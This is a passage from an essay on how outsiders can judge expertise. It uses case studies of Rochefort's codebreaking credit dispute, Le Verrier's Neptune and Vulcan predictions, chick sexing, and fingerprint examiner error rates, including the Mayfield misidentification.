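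The rivalry is well documented, though mostly by Rochefort's friends. Joseph Redman was the navy's director of communications, and his brother John ran OP-20-G. Vic Socotra's *None Dare Call It*, a blog post sympathetic to Rochefort, describes how the brothers had immediate access to the navy's senior officers and took credit for the intelligence behind Midway. In the 1944 account at Station HYPO, John Redman and his colleague Joseph Wenger tell Joseph Redman that their office had spotted the change in the date of the attack and that Pearl Harbor had missed it. When an officer from Hypo called on Joseph Redman in October 1943, Redman remarked that Pearl Harbor had missed the boat and that Washington had saved the day. The officer replied that Nimitz had read the dispatches and thought the reverse. The writer of this account is openly hostile to the Redmans and heard about the conversation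 second-hand, but he names people and files that readers could use to check his account.

Hypo formally belonged to the 14th Naval District, which had no real use for its work, and Rochefort treated Nimitz as his commander instead. This served the fleet well, but it left him with few allies in the chain of command back to Washington.

Cochran's suggestion poorly explains who opposed Rochefort. If the obstacle had been reasoning that only a specialist could follow, his fellow codebreakers should have been his best supporters and the fleet commander the hardest to convince. Nearly the opposite happened. OP-20-G had the same messages and knew the methods, although it had only begun to produce its own intelligence reports that spring. Nimitz had to take much of the work on trust, and he backed Rochefort throughout. The timing also fits the suggestion poorly, because Rochefort lost his post after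 Midway, when a superior who judged him purely on results had the best reason yet to keep him.

The difficulty of judging the codebreakers' work still helps explain why the Redmans' claim was believable. Superiors who could not follow the analysis needed the track record to tell which office had got the date right, and that record was secret. Nimitz had seen the forecasts as they arrived, so he knew that Hypo had been right. An admiral in Washington would have had to send for the files, and it was much easier to ask the Redmans. Rivalry was probably the main cause of Rochefort's removal, but it would have been harder to take the credit away from him if more people could have seen that he had earned it.

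## Neptune and Vulcan: what one famous success was worth

Rochefort's record was secret, so few of his superiors could use it, but the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had one of the most public records in the history of science. In 1846 he told observers where to look for an unknown planet, and they found it on the first night they tried. Thirteen years later he proposed unseen matter near the Sun on the same kind of evidence, and astronomers spent half a century searching there for a planet that did not exist.

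### A planet inferred from the motion of Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but earlier astronomers had recorded it 17 times and taken it for a star. Those old sightings did not fit the same orbit as the newer ones, even after astronomers allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. The gap between the predicted and observed positions almost disappeared around 1830, then grew larger than ever.

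Le Verrier took up the problem of Uranus's orbit in the summer of 1845. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, traces his work through the proceedings of the Paris Academy of Sciences. Le Verrier recalculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn, reworked the old sightings and 262 modern ones, and found that the gap between the planet's predicted and observed positions was real. He then argued against explaining it by a resisting medium in space, a large unseen moon or a collision with a comet. Some astronomers suspected that Newton's law of gravity failed so far from the Sun. Le Verrier treated this as a last resort because of the law's track record, since people had doubted it before and closer study had always upheld it.

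The remaining explanation was an unseen planet beyond Uranus. Finding it was hard because a heavy planet far away disturbs Uranus much like a lighter one closer to it. Nobody knew Uranus's undisturbed orbit either, because every observation included the disturbance. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) draws on a 1990 analysis by Lai and colleagues, who counted seven unknowns, four of them describing Uranus itself.

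Le Verrier needed a starting value for the distance and took it from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern with no theory behind it. The rule gives the planets' distances from the Sun as

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ,

in astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). With n = 6 it gives 19.6, close to the true distance of Uranus, and the next value is 38.8. Le Verrier started at about twice the distance of Uranus and looked for the mass and orbit that best removed the irregularities. By 31 August 1846 he had a complete orbit with a mean distance of 36.154 units, and he stated that the true value had to lie between 35.04 and 37.90. With the new planet included, the errors for Uranus fell to a few arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

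The manuscripts run to about 1,300 pages, apparently all in his own hand. Kent (2011) reports in *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery* that the computation involved a series with 144 terms. Each step followed from earlier ones, and a trained mathematician with months to spare could have repeated the work, so this wasn't a thick problem. But the chain of steps was far too long to be as direct as a thin argument, and most astronomers were observers who had neither the time nor the mathematics to follow it.

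George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, found a shortcut for judging Le Verrier's work. Airy had shown that predictions of Uranus's distance from the Sun were wrong, as well as those of its direction, and in June 1846 he asked Le Verrier whether the new planet would explain the error in distance too. Le Verrier answered at once, and his answer impressed Airy. The previous November, Airy had asked the same question of John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician working on the same problem, but Adams had not replied.

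Airy also knew that Adams had arrived at a position for the planet similar to Le Verrier's. The agreement was weaker evidence than two fully independent results would have been, because Adams and Le Verrier had both started from the Titius–Bode rule and used the same textbook on planetary disturbances.

### What Galle's discovery confirmed

Astronomers applauded Le Verrier's June paper, but few looked for the planet. In September he wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, who received the letter on the 23rd and got permission to search that night. A student, Heinrich d'Arrest, suggested comparing the sky with a new star chart. Galle read out the positions of stars until he came to one that was not on the chart. It had moved by the next night, which showed that it was not a star.

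Anyone could understand this check. According to Laskar, Le Verrier had predicted that Neptune's longitude, its direction as seen from the Sun on a 360-degree circle, would be 326°32′. The observed value was 327°24′, so the error was 52 arcminutes, or just under nine-tenths of a degree.

A random guess has a 2 in 360, or 1 in 180, chance of landing within one degree of the planet, since it can fall on either side. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a sound calculation would land that close, divided by the chance that a guess would. In June Le Verrier had put his own margin of error at about 10 degrees. If a sound calculation were equally likely to land anywhere within 10 degrees on either side, it would come within one degree a tenth of the time, and the ratio would be 0.1 × 180, or 18 to 1. If it came that close half the time, the ratio would be 90 to 1.

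Both figures compare Le Verrier with someone guessing blindly. They don't measure how much of his calculation was right, and the numbers Krajnović collected show that a good deal of it was wrong.

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance (astronomical units) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Period (years) | 217.4 | 227.3 | 164.8 |
| Eccentricity (0 is a circle) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
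| Mass (Sun = 1) | 0.00011 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 |

Neptune's true distance from the Sun lies well outside the limits Le Verrier had given. Yet his orbit accounted for nearly all the irregularities in Uranus's motion, so a good fit to the data had not guaranteed the right orbit. The discovery proved that there was a planet in roughly the predicted direction, but it did not prove the predicted orbit correct, because a wrong orbit could have pointed the same way in 1846.

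### Was it luck?

In March 1847 the Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that Galle's discovery of Neptune "must be regarded as a happy accident." Sears Cook Walker, an astronomer in Washington, had traced the planet in a star catalogue from 1795 and used the 50 years of motion since then to calculate a nearly circular orbit about 30 astronomical units from the Sun. Peirce argued that this was not the planet Le Verrier had described. *Neptune after one orbit*, a blog post on the anniversary of the discovery, summarizes his main argument, which was that the predicted and real planets happened to lie in nearly the same direction at the time of the search.

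The first replies had little to do with the mathematics. Edward Everett, Harvard's president, asked Peirce to suppress the announcement because the claim was so improbable. Peirce replied that an error in his calculations was even more improbable. The German mathematician Carl Jacobi called the claim monstrous and a disservice to astronomy. Airy accepted that the Americans had proved Le Verrier's orbit wrong, and Carl Friedrich Gauss viewed their work favourably. An outsider who only counted eminent names would have struggled to choose a side.

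Peirce was right that the agreement could not last. *Legacy and Refinements* (Whitmore, 2026), which recomputes the prediction, estimates from the two orbital periods that the predicted and real planets would be about 26 degrees apart after 50 years, so an observer relying on Le Verrier's prediction in 1896 would have searched the wrong part of the sky.

Le Verrier's orbit was also close to right for years well before the discovery. Working back along his published orbit puts his planet within about three degrees of the real Neptune in 1822. Uranus had passed Neptune in about that year, and the decades around it supplied the most useful evidence, so any orbit that fitted the data had to put the planet in roughly the right direction during that period. Le Verrier's orbit did so because it was elongated. His planet averaged only about 1.7 degrees a year, against 2.2 for Neptune, but he placed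 it near its closest point to the Sun, where it would have moved at about 2 degrees a year and been only 33 astronomical units away.

*The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), a review of the evidence for another undiscovered planet, makes a further argument against pure luck. The pull on Uranus depends on the planet's mass divided by the square of its distance, and the review says Le Verrier and Adams predicted this ratio much more accurately than the mass or the distance alone. Le Verrier's ratio was more accurate than his mass but less accurate than his distance. His mass was about twice the true value, his mean distance was 20% too large, and his ratio was roughly 40% too high.

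The general direction therefore came from skill, and the last few degrees came partly from luck. Adams's predictions ranged over about 20 degrees, which suggests how much small changes in the working could move the answer. A fair judge would credit Le Verrier with getting within his own 10-degree margin. A blind guess would do that 1 time in 18, so the evidence for his skill is again about 18 to 1, which is strong but far from proof that he could repeat it.

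### The second prediction

Le Verrier then went back to Mercury, which he had studied before Uranus. He had predicted the start of its passage across the Sun on 8 May 1845 to within 18 seconds, while the Berlin tables were off by 77. An outsider would have counted this as a success, and an American observer thought it marvellous. But *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) reports that the error so shook Le Verrier's confidence that he stopped the printing of his tables.

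In 1859 Le Verrier published a problem with Mercury's orbit. Its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. He calculated that their pull should move the perihelion 527 arcseconds a century, but it was moving 38 more than that. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb corrected the excess to 43 in 1882, which is also the modern value. Le Verrier was therefore right that something was missing from the theory, and his figure was close.

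Le Verrier proposed that there was unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. A single planet about halfway between Mercury and the Sun would need roughly the mass of Mercury, and he doubted that astronomers could have missed such a bright object during a total eclipse. He preferred the explanation of a ring of small bodies, and he urged astronomers to check whether any of the spots they saw on the Sun was a small planet passing in front of it (a transit).

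In December a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to say that he had seen one. On 26 March, months before Le Verrier published, he had watched a small round spot cross the Sun in about 77 minutes. Le Verrier arrived unannounced on the last day of the year, questioned him about his instruments and left convinced. Within a week he had worked out an orbit of just under 20 days, and by February 1860 the planet was called Vulcan.

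Le Verrier's success with Neptune made people readier to believe in Vulcan. In his letter to Le Verrier, Lescarbault praised the "wonderful power of calculation" that had found Neptune and said he believed the spot he had seen was one of the bodies Le Verrier had predicted. Britain's Royal Astronomical Society called the sighting a "second triumphant conclusion" to Le Verrier's theoretical work. PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, an excerpt from a history of the search, concludes that belief in the planet rested equally on his reputation and on the logic of the argument. *Urbain Le Verrier and the hypothetical Planet Vulcan* (Tietz, 2019) also credits his reputation and the Neptune discovery. In 1846 Le Verrier had struggled to get anyone to look for Neptune, but in 1860 observers in Australia and India watched the Sun for days, and others prepared to travel to Spain and North Africa for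 the July eclipse.

It was reasonable to take Le Verrier's proposal of Vulcan seriously, but a mistake to treat Lescarbault's sighting as confirmation. Le Verrier had told Galle where to look for Neptune, and a planet anywhere else would have counted against him. He had given no date or position for Vulcan, so a dark spot crossing the Sun at almost any time would have seemed to fit. After Lescarbault's report came out, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf searched old sunspot records and found 21 more candidates.

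Even if Lescarbault had seen a planet, it was too small to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. He put the spot's apparent width at a quarter of Mercury's, and PBS reports that his notes allowed a true diameter as small as a twentieth of Mercury's. At Mercury's density, a body with a quarter of its diameter would have 1/64 of its mass, and one with a twentieth would have 1/8,000.

### Searches that found nothing

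Two of Wolf's candidates seemed to match Lescarbault's spot, and another astronomer used them to predict a transit between 29 March and 7 April 1860. An observer in Madras checked the Sun every few minutes from 27 March to 10 April, and others watched from Victoria and Sydney, but nobody saw Vulcan. Emmanuel Liais, who was hostile to Le Verrier, said he had been watching the Sun from Brazil through a stronger telescope at the moment of Lescarbault's sighting and had seen nothing unusual. Observers at the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869 found nothing either. Le Verrier still believed in the planet when he died in 1877.

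The more likely a search was to succeed if a claim were true, the more its failure counts against the claim. Suppose an eclipse search has a 90% chance of finding a planet the size of Mercury and a 5% chance of finding a small one lost in the Sun's glare. One failure cuts the odds that the large planet exists to a tenth of their original value. The odds for the small one only fall to 95% of their original value, and after ten independent failures they are still at about 60% of it. Believers in Vulcan could also reasonably say that the calculated orbit was off and people had watched on the wrong days, since the orbit was based on one amateur's sighting.

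An astronomer can record a planet without recognizing it. James Challis, who ran the Cambridge Observatory, began searching in July 1846 for Neptune, the first planet Le Verrier predicted. He recorded it on 4 and 12 August. He began comparing the two nights' lists to test his method, but he stopped at the 39th star, satisfied that it worked, and so missed Neptune, which was 49th.

Apparent successes near the Sun were just as hard to interpret. At the American eclipse of 1878, James Craig Watson, an experienced discoverer of asteroids, reported two unknown objects near the Sun, and Lewis Swift, a well-known comet hunter, reported another. After both men corrected their positions, their reports no longer matched, and together they implied either four new planets or none. Watson had marked his positions in pencil on paper circles during an eclipse of less than three minutes. His rival Christian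 Peters argued that Watson had seen two ordinary stars, and most astronomers came to agree.

Astronomers disagreed about when to stop looking for Vulcan, because no single failed search settled the matter. Edward Holden declared the question settled after searching the sky with a telescope during the 1883 eclipse. W. W. Campbell, a later director of California's Lick Observatory, was equally sceptical, but he sent out cameras built for the search. Before the 1905 eclipse he said a negative result would be "scarcely less valuable" than a discovery. Cloud and dust spoiled that attempt. In 1908 the cameras recorded 300 stars, all of them already known, including some about 16 times fainter than the faintest the naked eye can see.

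That failure was much easier for an outsider to interpret. The faint stars on the plates showed that the cameras could have recorded a planet of the same brightness, so believers could no longer blame the glare unless they supposed Vulcan was even fainter. They could instead propose a swarm of very small bodies, but at Lescarbault's smallest size, about 8,000 of them would have been needed to equal Mercury's mass.

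### A problem of a different kind

In November 1915 Albert Einstein used general relativity, his new theory of gravity, to calculate Mercury's motion, and it accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds without any extra matter. Le Verrier had calculated the discrepancy well but attributed it to the wrong cause.

Le Verrier's method could not have shown him that Newton's law was at fault. In both cases he subtracted the pull of the known planets, found a remainder and asked what unseen mass would produce it. This approach assumes that Newton's law is exact, and a small error in the law leaves a remainder that looks just like the effect of a hidden planet. Whitmore's *The Mercury Puzzle* (2026) puts the effect of relativity on an orbit at Neptune's distance at about a hundredth of an arcsecond a century, far too small to matter in 1846. For Mercury, so close to the Sun, relativity accounted for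 the whole remainder. The people who had earlier questioned Newton's law over Uranus thought it might fail at great distances, rather than near the Sun.

Suppose Le Verrier's method finds the hidden body 90% of the time when there is one. If q is the probability that unseen matter is the cause at all, his chance of success is

0.9 × q.

Neptune was good evidence for the 0.9. As one more success for Newton's law, it also raised q, but only a little, because it came from the outer solar system. If q was 50%, his chance was 45%, and however many other distant planets he found, it could hardly have risen above 50%. An outsider in 1860 who wanted to improve on the record would have had to ask what the two problems had in common and whether they differed in any important way, and even the best physicists of the day could not have answered the second question.

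Changing the law of gravity didn't immediately work either. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity falls off with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This accounted for Mercury but gave the wrong motion for the Moon. In 1859 Le Verrier had good reason to prefer a method that had just led to the discovery of a planet.

### Early success and the wider community

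The attention Vulcan received raises the broader question of what happens when a whole community gives extra weight to the people with the best records. Huang found in a simple model that this can make the community less accurate. Simulated scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, choosing among six possible values from 0 to 1. At each of 100 steps, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some more carelessly than others. They also average in the opinions of the colleagues who have predicted the tosses best so far. The pickiest scientists listen to the top 5% and the least picky to the top half.

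Huang compared this community with one whose members ranked each other the same way but formed their beliefs only from their own tosses. Over 600 runs, the scientists who listened to the best performers did worse, because some scientists had good early records through luck and their errors spread. After that, everyone held similar opinions, and the records could no longer separate the better scientists from the rest. In Huang's example, a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and two scientists put the figure at 70% and 72%. It would take about 8,400 tosses to tell them apart by their predictions, using the usual standard of two standard deviations.

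Waiting helped most. When the scientists ignored one another until the 51st toss, listening to the best performers greatly improved their accuracy. Having half of them choose their informants at random helped only modestly.

The simulated scientists all have their own evidence, and Huang notes that none is a complete novice, so the lesson for a layperson is indirect. A field's most respected scientist may owe that position partly to early luck, and the agreement of colleagues who followed that scientist adds little. Vulcan resembles the model in one respect, because Wolf had looked at his sunspots for years without finding planets among them, then found 21 candidates after Le Verrier endorsed one. But Le Verrier's reputation did not come from luck alone, and the model leaves out a cause of his error about Vulcan, since every simulated scientist faces the same problem throughout.

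In *The General Factor Of Correctness*, a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether people who are right about one disputed question tend to be right about unrelated ones. If they do, someone who knows no economics could pick economists by checking which of them were right early about when people first settled the Americas.

Alexander lists several things that could look like such a general ability without being one. People who always side with the experts will score well, so he would count only the cases where someone departs from expert consensus. Intelligence or education might explain the rest. A few people who are wrong about nearly everything could create the correlation even if there were no pattern among people who do better than average. And the skill might just be calibration, meaning that the things a person calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the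 time.

Alexander's own evidence is weak. In a survey of readers of the forum LessWrong, better calibration correlated with belief in global warming (0.13) and support for immigration (0.06). Each correlation accounts for less than 2% of the variation in those views. Alexander calls his measure of calibration very ad hoc, and the readers of one forum are not a representative sample of other people.

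Alexander found the Good Judgment Project more intriguing. The forecasting study, funded by an American intelligence research agency, asked a few thousand volunteers to estimate the probabilities of world events. The same small group kept beating the others by more than chance could explain, and reportedly beat professional intelligence analysts by as much as 30%, though many of its members knew little about international relations. These forecasters had answered many questions, while Le Verrier's fame rested mostly on one planet. But all the questions were about international affairs, so Alexander wanted to see them forecast sports results, industry trends and the findings of the next space probe, to test whether their skill carried over to other fields.

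## Chick sexers and fingerprint examiners: accuracy measured without explanation

A professional chick sexer sorts about a million newly hatched birds a year into males and females. About a month later, any males mistakenly kept as hens can be identified by their combs, so a hatchery owner can learn how accurate a sexer is without knowing what the sexer looks for. Fingerprint examiners also compare small shapes by eye and struggle to say exactly how they decide, but in real cases they usually never find out whether they were right. Courts accepted their evidence for about a century before anyone measured its accuracy on a large scale.

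### A rule for sexing chicks

Egg producers have no use for male chicks, so they want to stop feeding them as early as possible. In the 1920s Japanese researchers found a way to tell the sexes apart on the day of hatching. The sexer gently opens the chick's vent and spends about half a second looking at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide. One sexer quoted a colleague as saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." An early article reprinted by Canadian Poultry Magazine includes a letter asking whether the method worked only for a few Japanese with "an extra sense".

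Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested how much of the skill would fit into a short instruction. They began by watching and interviewing Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks in 50 years. They asked him to circle the part that mattered in each of 18 published pictures. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference. Some sexers could already put part of the rule into words, calling males "round" and females "pointy", but none of the five professionals interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram of it in training.

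The psychologists then asked 36 students and academics with no experience of chicks to judge the sex of the chicks in the 18 pictures, nine of each sex. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and what shape to look for. When they judged the pictures again in a different order, their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The other half got no instruction, and their accuracy fell from 59% to 54%. The five professionals, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, scored 72%.

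A minute of instruction had not made the novices better sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types, and when Biederman and Shiffrar weighted them by how often each type occurs, the professionals' expected score rose to 84%, against 90% for the instructed novices. One photograph made a female's bead look convex, and all five professionals got it wrong. With a live chick, a sexer can squeeze the bead and watch it change shape, and the professionals said their best accuracy at work was above 99%. The novices had no training in handling a bird.

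Another reason to discount the 84% is that the psychologists tested their rule on the same 18 pictures they had used to work it out. The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the rule describes what professionals do. The correlation between how hard novices and professionals found each picture rose from 0.21 before the novices were instructed to 0.82 afterwards.

So two psychologists, Biederman and Shiffrar, were able to describe on one page much of a skill that had seemed impossible to put into words. Carlson knew where to look but had not described the contrast in shape himself. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that further years of practice go mostly into learning rare types in which the usual contrast is hard to see.

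### What experts leave out

Unlike chick sexers, surgeons are known for explaining their work, since they teach their procedures aloud. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills* (2014), Maura Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching how to cut an emergency airway in a patient's throat, then compared the lessons with a full list of steps compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions.

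In their own interviews, the three surgeons described 44% of the steps unprompted and about two-thirds once the interviewer asked structured questions. So some knowledge that seems tacit can be put into words when someone asks the right questions. But the list of steps also came from interviews, so it couldn't include a step that every surgeon failed to mention, and three surgeons are too few to give a general rate.

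Horsey argues that experts who seem to recognise something as a whole are using separate cues without noticing. His best evidence comes from reading. When experimenters asked "Is it a flower?" and then showed the word "rows", readers often said yes, which suggests that they had turned the letters into sounds without being aware of it, even though most people feel that they take in a word at a glance. Experts who use such cues may still not be able to identify them by introspection. When Britain needed people to identify aircraft in 1940, the enthusiasts who could already do it didn't know how they had learned or how to teach others, and the training centres had to work partly by trial and error.

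So an outsider shouldn't take an expert's failure to explain a conclusion as evidence of incompetence. Outsiders should also be somewhat cautious about fluent explanations, because the surgeons taught fluently while leaving out half the steps.

### When practice makes a judgement reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and his fellow psychologist Gary Klein for studying fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009), they agreed that an intuitive judgement should be trusted only if two conditions hold. First, there must be stable relationships between cues the expert can perceive and what happens next. Second, the expert must have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that an expert's own confidence is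 a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker players can develop real skill although luck decides many hands. But in a field with no stable cues, such as picking individual stocks, practice can produce confidence but not skill. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a New York doctor who was admired for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands, and was giving them the disease.

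Chick sexing meets both conditions unusually well. Trainees sort live birds and an expert checks them. When professionals disagreed about a bird, they cut it open to check its sex organs. Sexers also had a stronger reason than people in most professions to notice small differences in skill. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct call and deducted 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer broke even at an accuracy of 35 in 36, or 97.2%. At 960 birds an hour, a sexer would have earned about $2.70 an hour at 98% accuracy and about $7.50 at 99.4%.

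Even here the feedback was incomplete. Sexers could hide doubtful calls by classing the chick as male, because males were thrown out and nobody would find out if one had been female.

Fingerprints meet the first condition, because impressions of the same finger share real detail. An examiner compares a "latent" print, left by accident and often smudged or partial, with a clear print taken from a known person. The examiner may identify the two as coming from the same source, rule that out, or call the comparison inconclusive. The second condition is mostly unmet after training. A colleague normally checks an identification, but that colleague doesn't know the true source either. A conviction isn't an independent check, since the fingerprint may have helped to produce it.

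### The Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent it to the FBI, whose computer searched its database and returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner concluded that the fingerprint belonged to the fourth, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the identification, and the head of the unit agreed.

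In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to argue the case, and on 6 May the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness. In a sworn statement to the judge, it called the match a "100% positive identification". An independent examiner appointed by the court agreed with the FBI on 19 May. The same day, the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the US government later apologised and paid him $2 million.

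The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General examined the mistake in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The two men's prints were unusually alike. After finding about ten points in common, the examiners began using Mayfield's clear print to decide what they were seeing in the blurred one, and they explained away the differences. The first examiner didn't know that Mayfield was a Muslim, but the investigators thought his religion probably made the laboratory slower to reconsider after the Spanish objected.

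The close resemblance was partly a result of searching so many prints. By 2011 the FBI's database held prints from about 580 million fingers. If a random finger had a 1 in 100 million chance of resembling a latent print that closely, a search of that size would turn up about six such fingers, all from innocent people. An examiner who had learned by comparing prints from suspects named by detectives would seldom have seen an innocent person's print that similar.

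The evidence must have looked very strong to the judge, because four trained examiners had agreed. But each of the last three knew the previous examiner's conclusion, which is the weakness Goldman identified in agreement among experts who follow one another. The FBI discounted the conclusion of the Spanish examiners, the only ones who had reached theirs independently.

### Counting errors without asking for reasons

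After the Madrid error, an FBI review committee recommended testing examiners directly. Researchers do this with a black-box study, which the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs defines as one that measures the accuracy of outcomes without information on how examiners reach them. The researchers collect prints from known fingers, so they know the right answer for every pair, and give the pairs to examiners without the answers.

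For *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues recruited 169 practising examiners, most of them volunteers. Each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, of which 520 matched and 224 did not. To make the non-matching pairs hard, the researchers took them from searches of the FBI database, which is also how Mayfield's name had come up.

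Examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs, and 85% of them made at least one such mistake. Yet 65% said they were unaware of having made a wrong exclusion since their training. This would be expected where feedback is missing, and laboratories check exclusions less often than identifications. Ulery and colleagues offer other reasons for the gap between the two error rates, including the profession's view that a false identification is the worse error. Examiners with more years of experience were not significantly more accurate. This also fits Kahneman and Klein's account, since examiners get practice from casework but don't learn whether their conclusions were correct.

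Seven months later, the same team retested some of the examiners on pairs they had already judged. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that examiners repeated none of the four false identifications on the retest list but 30% of their wrong exclusions. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* covers a similar test of palm prints. The FBI's database has grown since 2011, and larger databases contain more close look-alikes, so Hicklin and colleagues ran a new test in 2022 with pairs drawn from the current system. The results, published in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), showed no evidence that false identifications had increased.

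| Test | Examiners | False identifications | Wrong exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, published 2011 | 169 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Palm prints | 226 | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Fingerprints, published 2025 | 156 | 0.2% | 4.2% |

The last row counts prints that examiners rejected as unusable, which lowers the percentages. Counting the 2011 study the same way gives 5.3% wrong exclusions, so the apparent improvement is small.

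For *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data* (2021), Busey, Heise and colleagues recorded the gaze of 121 examiners as they compared prints. Those who missed an identification that most other examiners made tended to spend less time on the comparison and to look at fewer regions. A supervisor could act on these findings even if no examiner could describe what a match looks like.

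### What the error rate tells a juror

In the 2022 test, examiners made an identification on 62.6% of matching pairs and 0.2% of non-matching ones. An identification was therefore about 300 times as likely for a matching pair as for a non-matching one, which makes it much stronger evidence than most of what a jury hears. If other facts already suggest an even chance that the suspect left the print, an identification raises the probability to more than 99%.

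The starting probability may be much lower for a candidate found through a database search. Suppose there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that a particular candidate left the print, which is plausible when the crime took place in Spain and the records are mostly American. The same identification then raises the probability to just 23%. The suspect would still probably be innocent, even if the examiner were as careful as ever and the test results were entirely accurate.

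An independent second opinion would help a great deal. In both FBI fingerprint tests, no two examiners made the same false identification, so a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would probably have caught all of these errors. In the Mayfield case, the examiners who checked the identification knew the first examiner's answer. Wrong exclusions are harder to catch this way because some pairs mislead many examiners. In the 2022 test, other examiners reproduced 15% of the wrong exclusions.

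The error rate for a whole profession may also be a poor guide to the accuracy of a particular witness. One participant made most of the false identifications in the 2022 test, and the tests are too short to show whether a given witness is similarly error-prone. Each examiner in the 2011 study saw about 33 non-matching pairs. Someone who got all 33 right could still have a true error rate of nearly 9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, report that each examiner in 2022 was assigned 80 non-matching pairs. A perfect score on those would lower that upper limit on the error rate only to about 4%.

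There are other reasons for caution. The participants knew they were taking a test, which may have made them more careful than usual, or less careful because a mistake couldn't send anyone to prison. In the 2022 test, they couldn't skip or reorder pairs, but some never finished, and the researchers received 14,224 of a possible 15,600 responses. If the people who didn't finish were less accurate than the rest, the published error rates are too low. An examiner can also avoid mistakes by rarely reaching a conclusion. One participant in the 2011 study made no wrong exclusions but correctly excluded only 5% of the non-matching pairs.

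Laboratories could learn more by slipping prints of known origin into ordinary casework. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, describes one such blind test with 373 prints. The test also covered the computer search, which listed the correct source among its top ten candidates only 41.7% of the time. Regular blind tests would give examiners some of the feedback that chick sexers get, and would gradually build each examiner's track record.

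### Reputation and measured accuracy

Without such a record, people usually judge an expert by experience and standing. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether that works by running six workshops for 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. After brief introductions, participants privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on questions about their field. They then answered five to ten questions with known numerical answers, discussed their estimates, and answered again.

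The specialists agreed closely about who would do well, and they rated themselves much as others rated them (a correlation of 0.85). The ratings tended to follow years of experience but barely predicted accuracy. Across the workshops, the correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, where a negative number means that more highly rated people tended to be closer to the truth. None of these correlations with error was statistically significant.

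That doesn't prove reputation is worthless, because each workshop had at most 25 people, and a moderate relationship can easily go undetected in a group that small. Most of the correlations were negative. Their average, weighted by workshop size, was about −0.18 in both rounds, so reputation accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in accuracy. Nearly all the participants were professionals of some kind, and the study wasn't designed to compare them with laypeople. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally know more than laypeople about their own subject, so the result is a reason for caution about using reputation to choose among experts.

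They also conclude that "track records", meaning things like a list of publications, are often a poor guide. They did not test whether people who answered earlier questions correctly also answered later ones correctly, and they recommend testing people to find the accurate ones. Discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop, and the group's average estimate afterwards was usually at least as accurate as that of its most respected member.

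In the magazine article *How Expert Are the Experts?*, the forecasting researcher Armstrong (1981) claimed that expertise beyond a minimal level adds almost nothing to the accuracy of forecasts, and he advised businesses to hire the cheapest expert. But most of his evidence came from the stock market, where Kahneman and Klein would expect experts to learn very little. Weather forecasters, who find out within days whether they were right, do improve with experience.

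### How American courts decide which experts to hear

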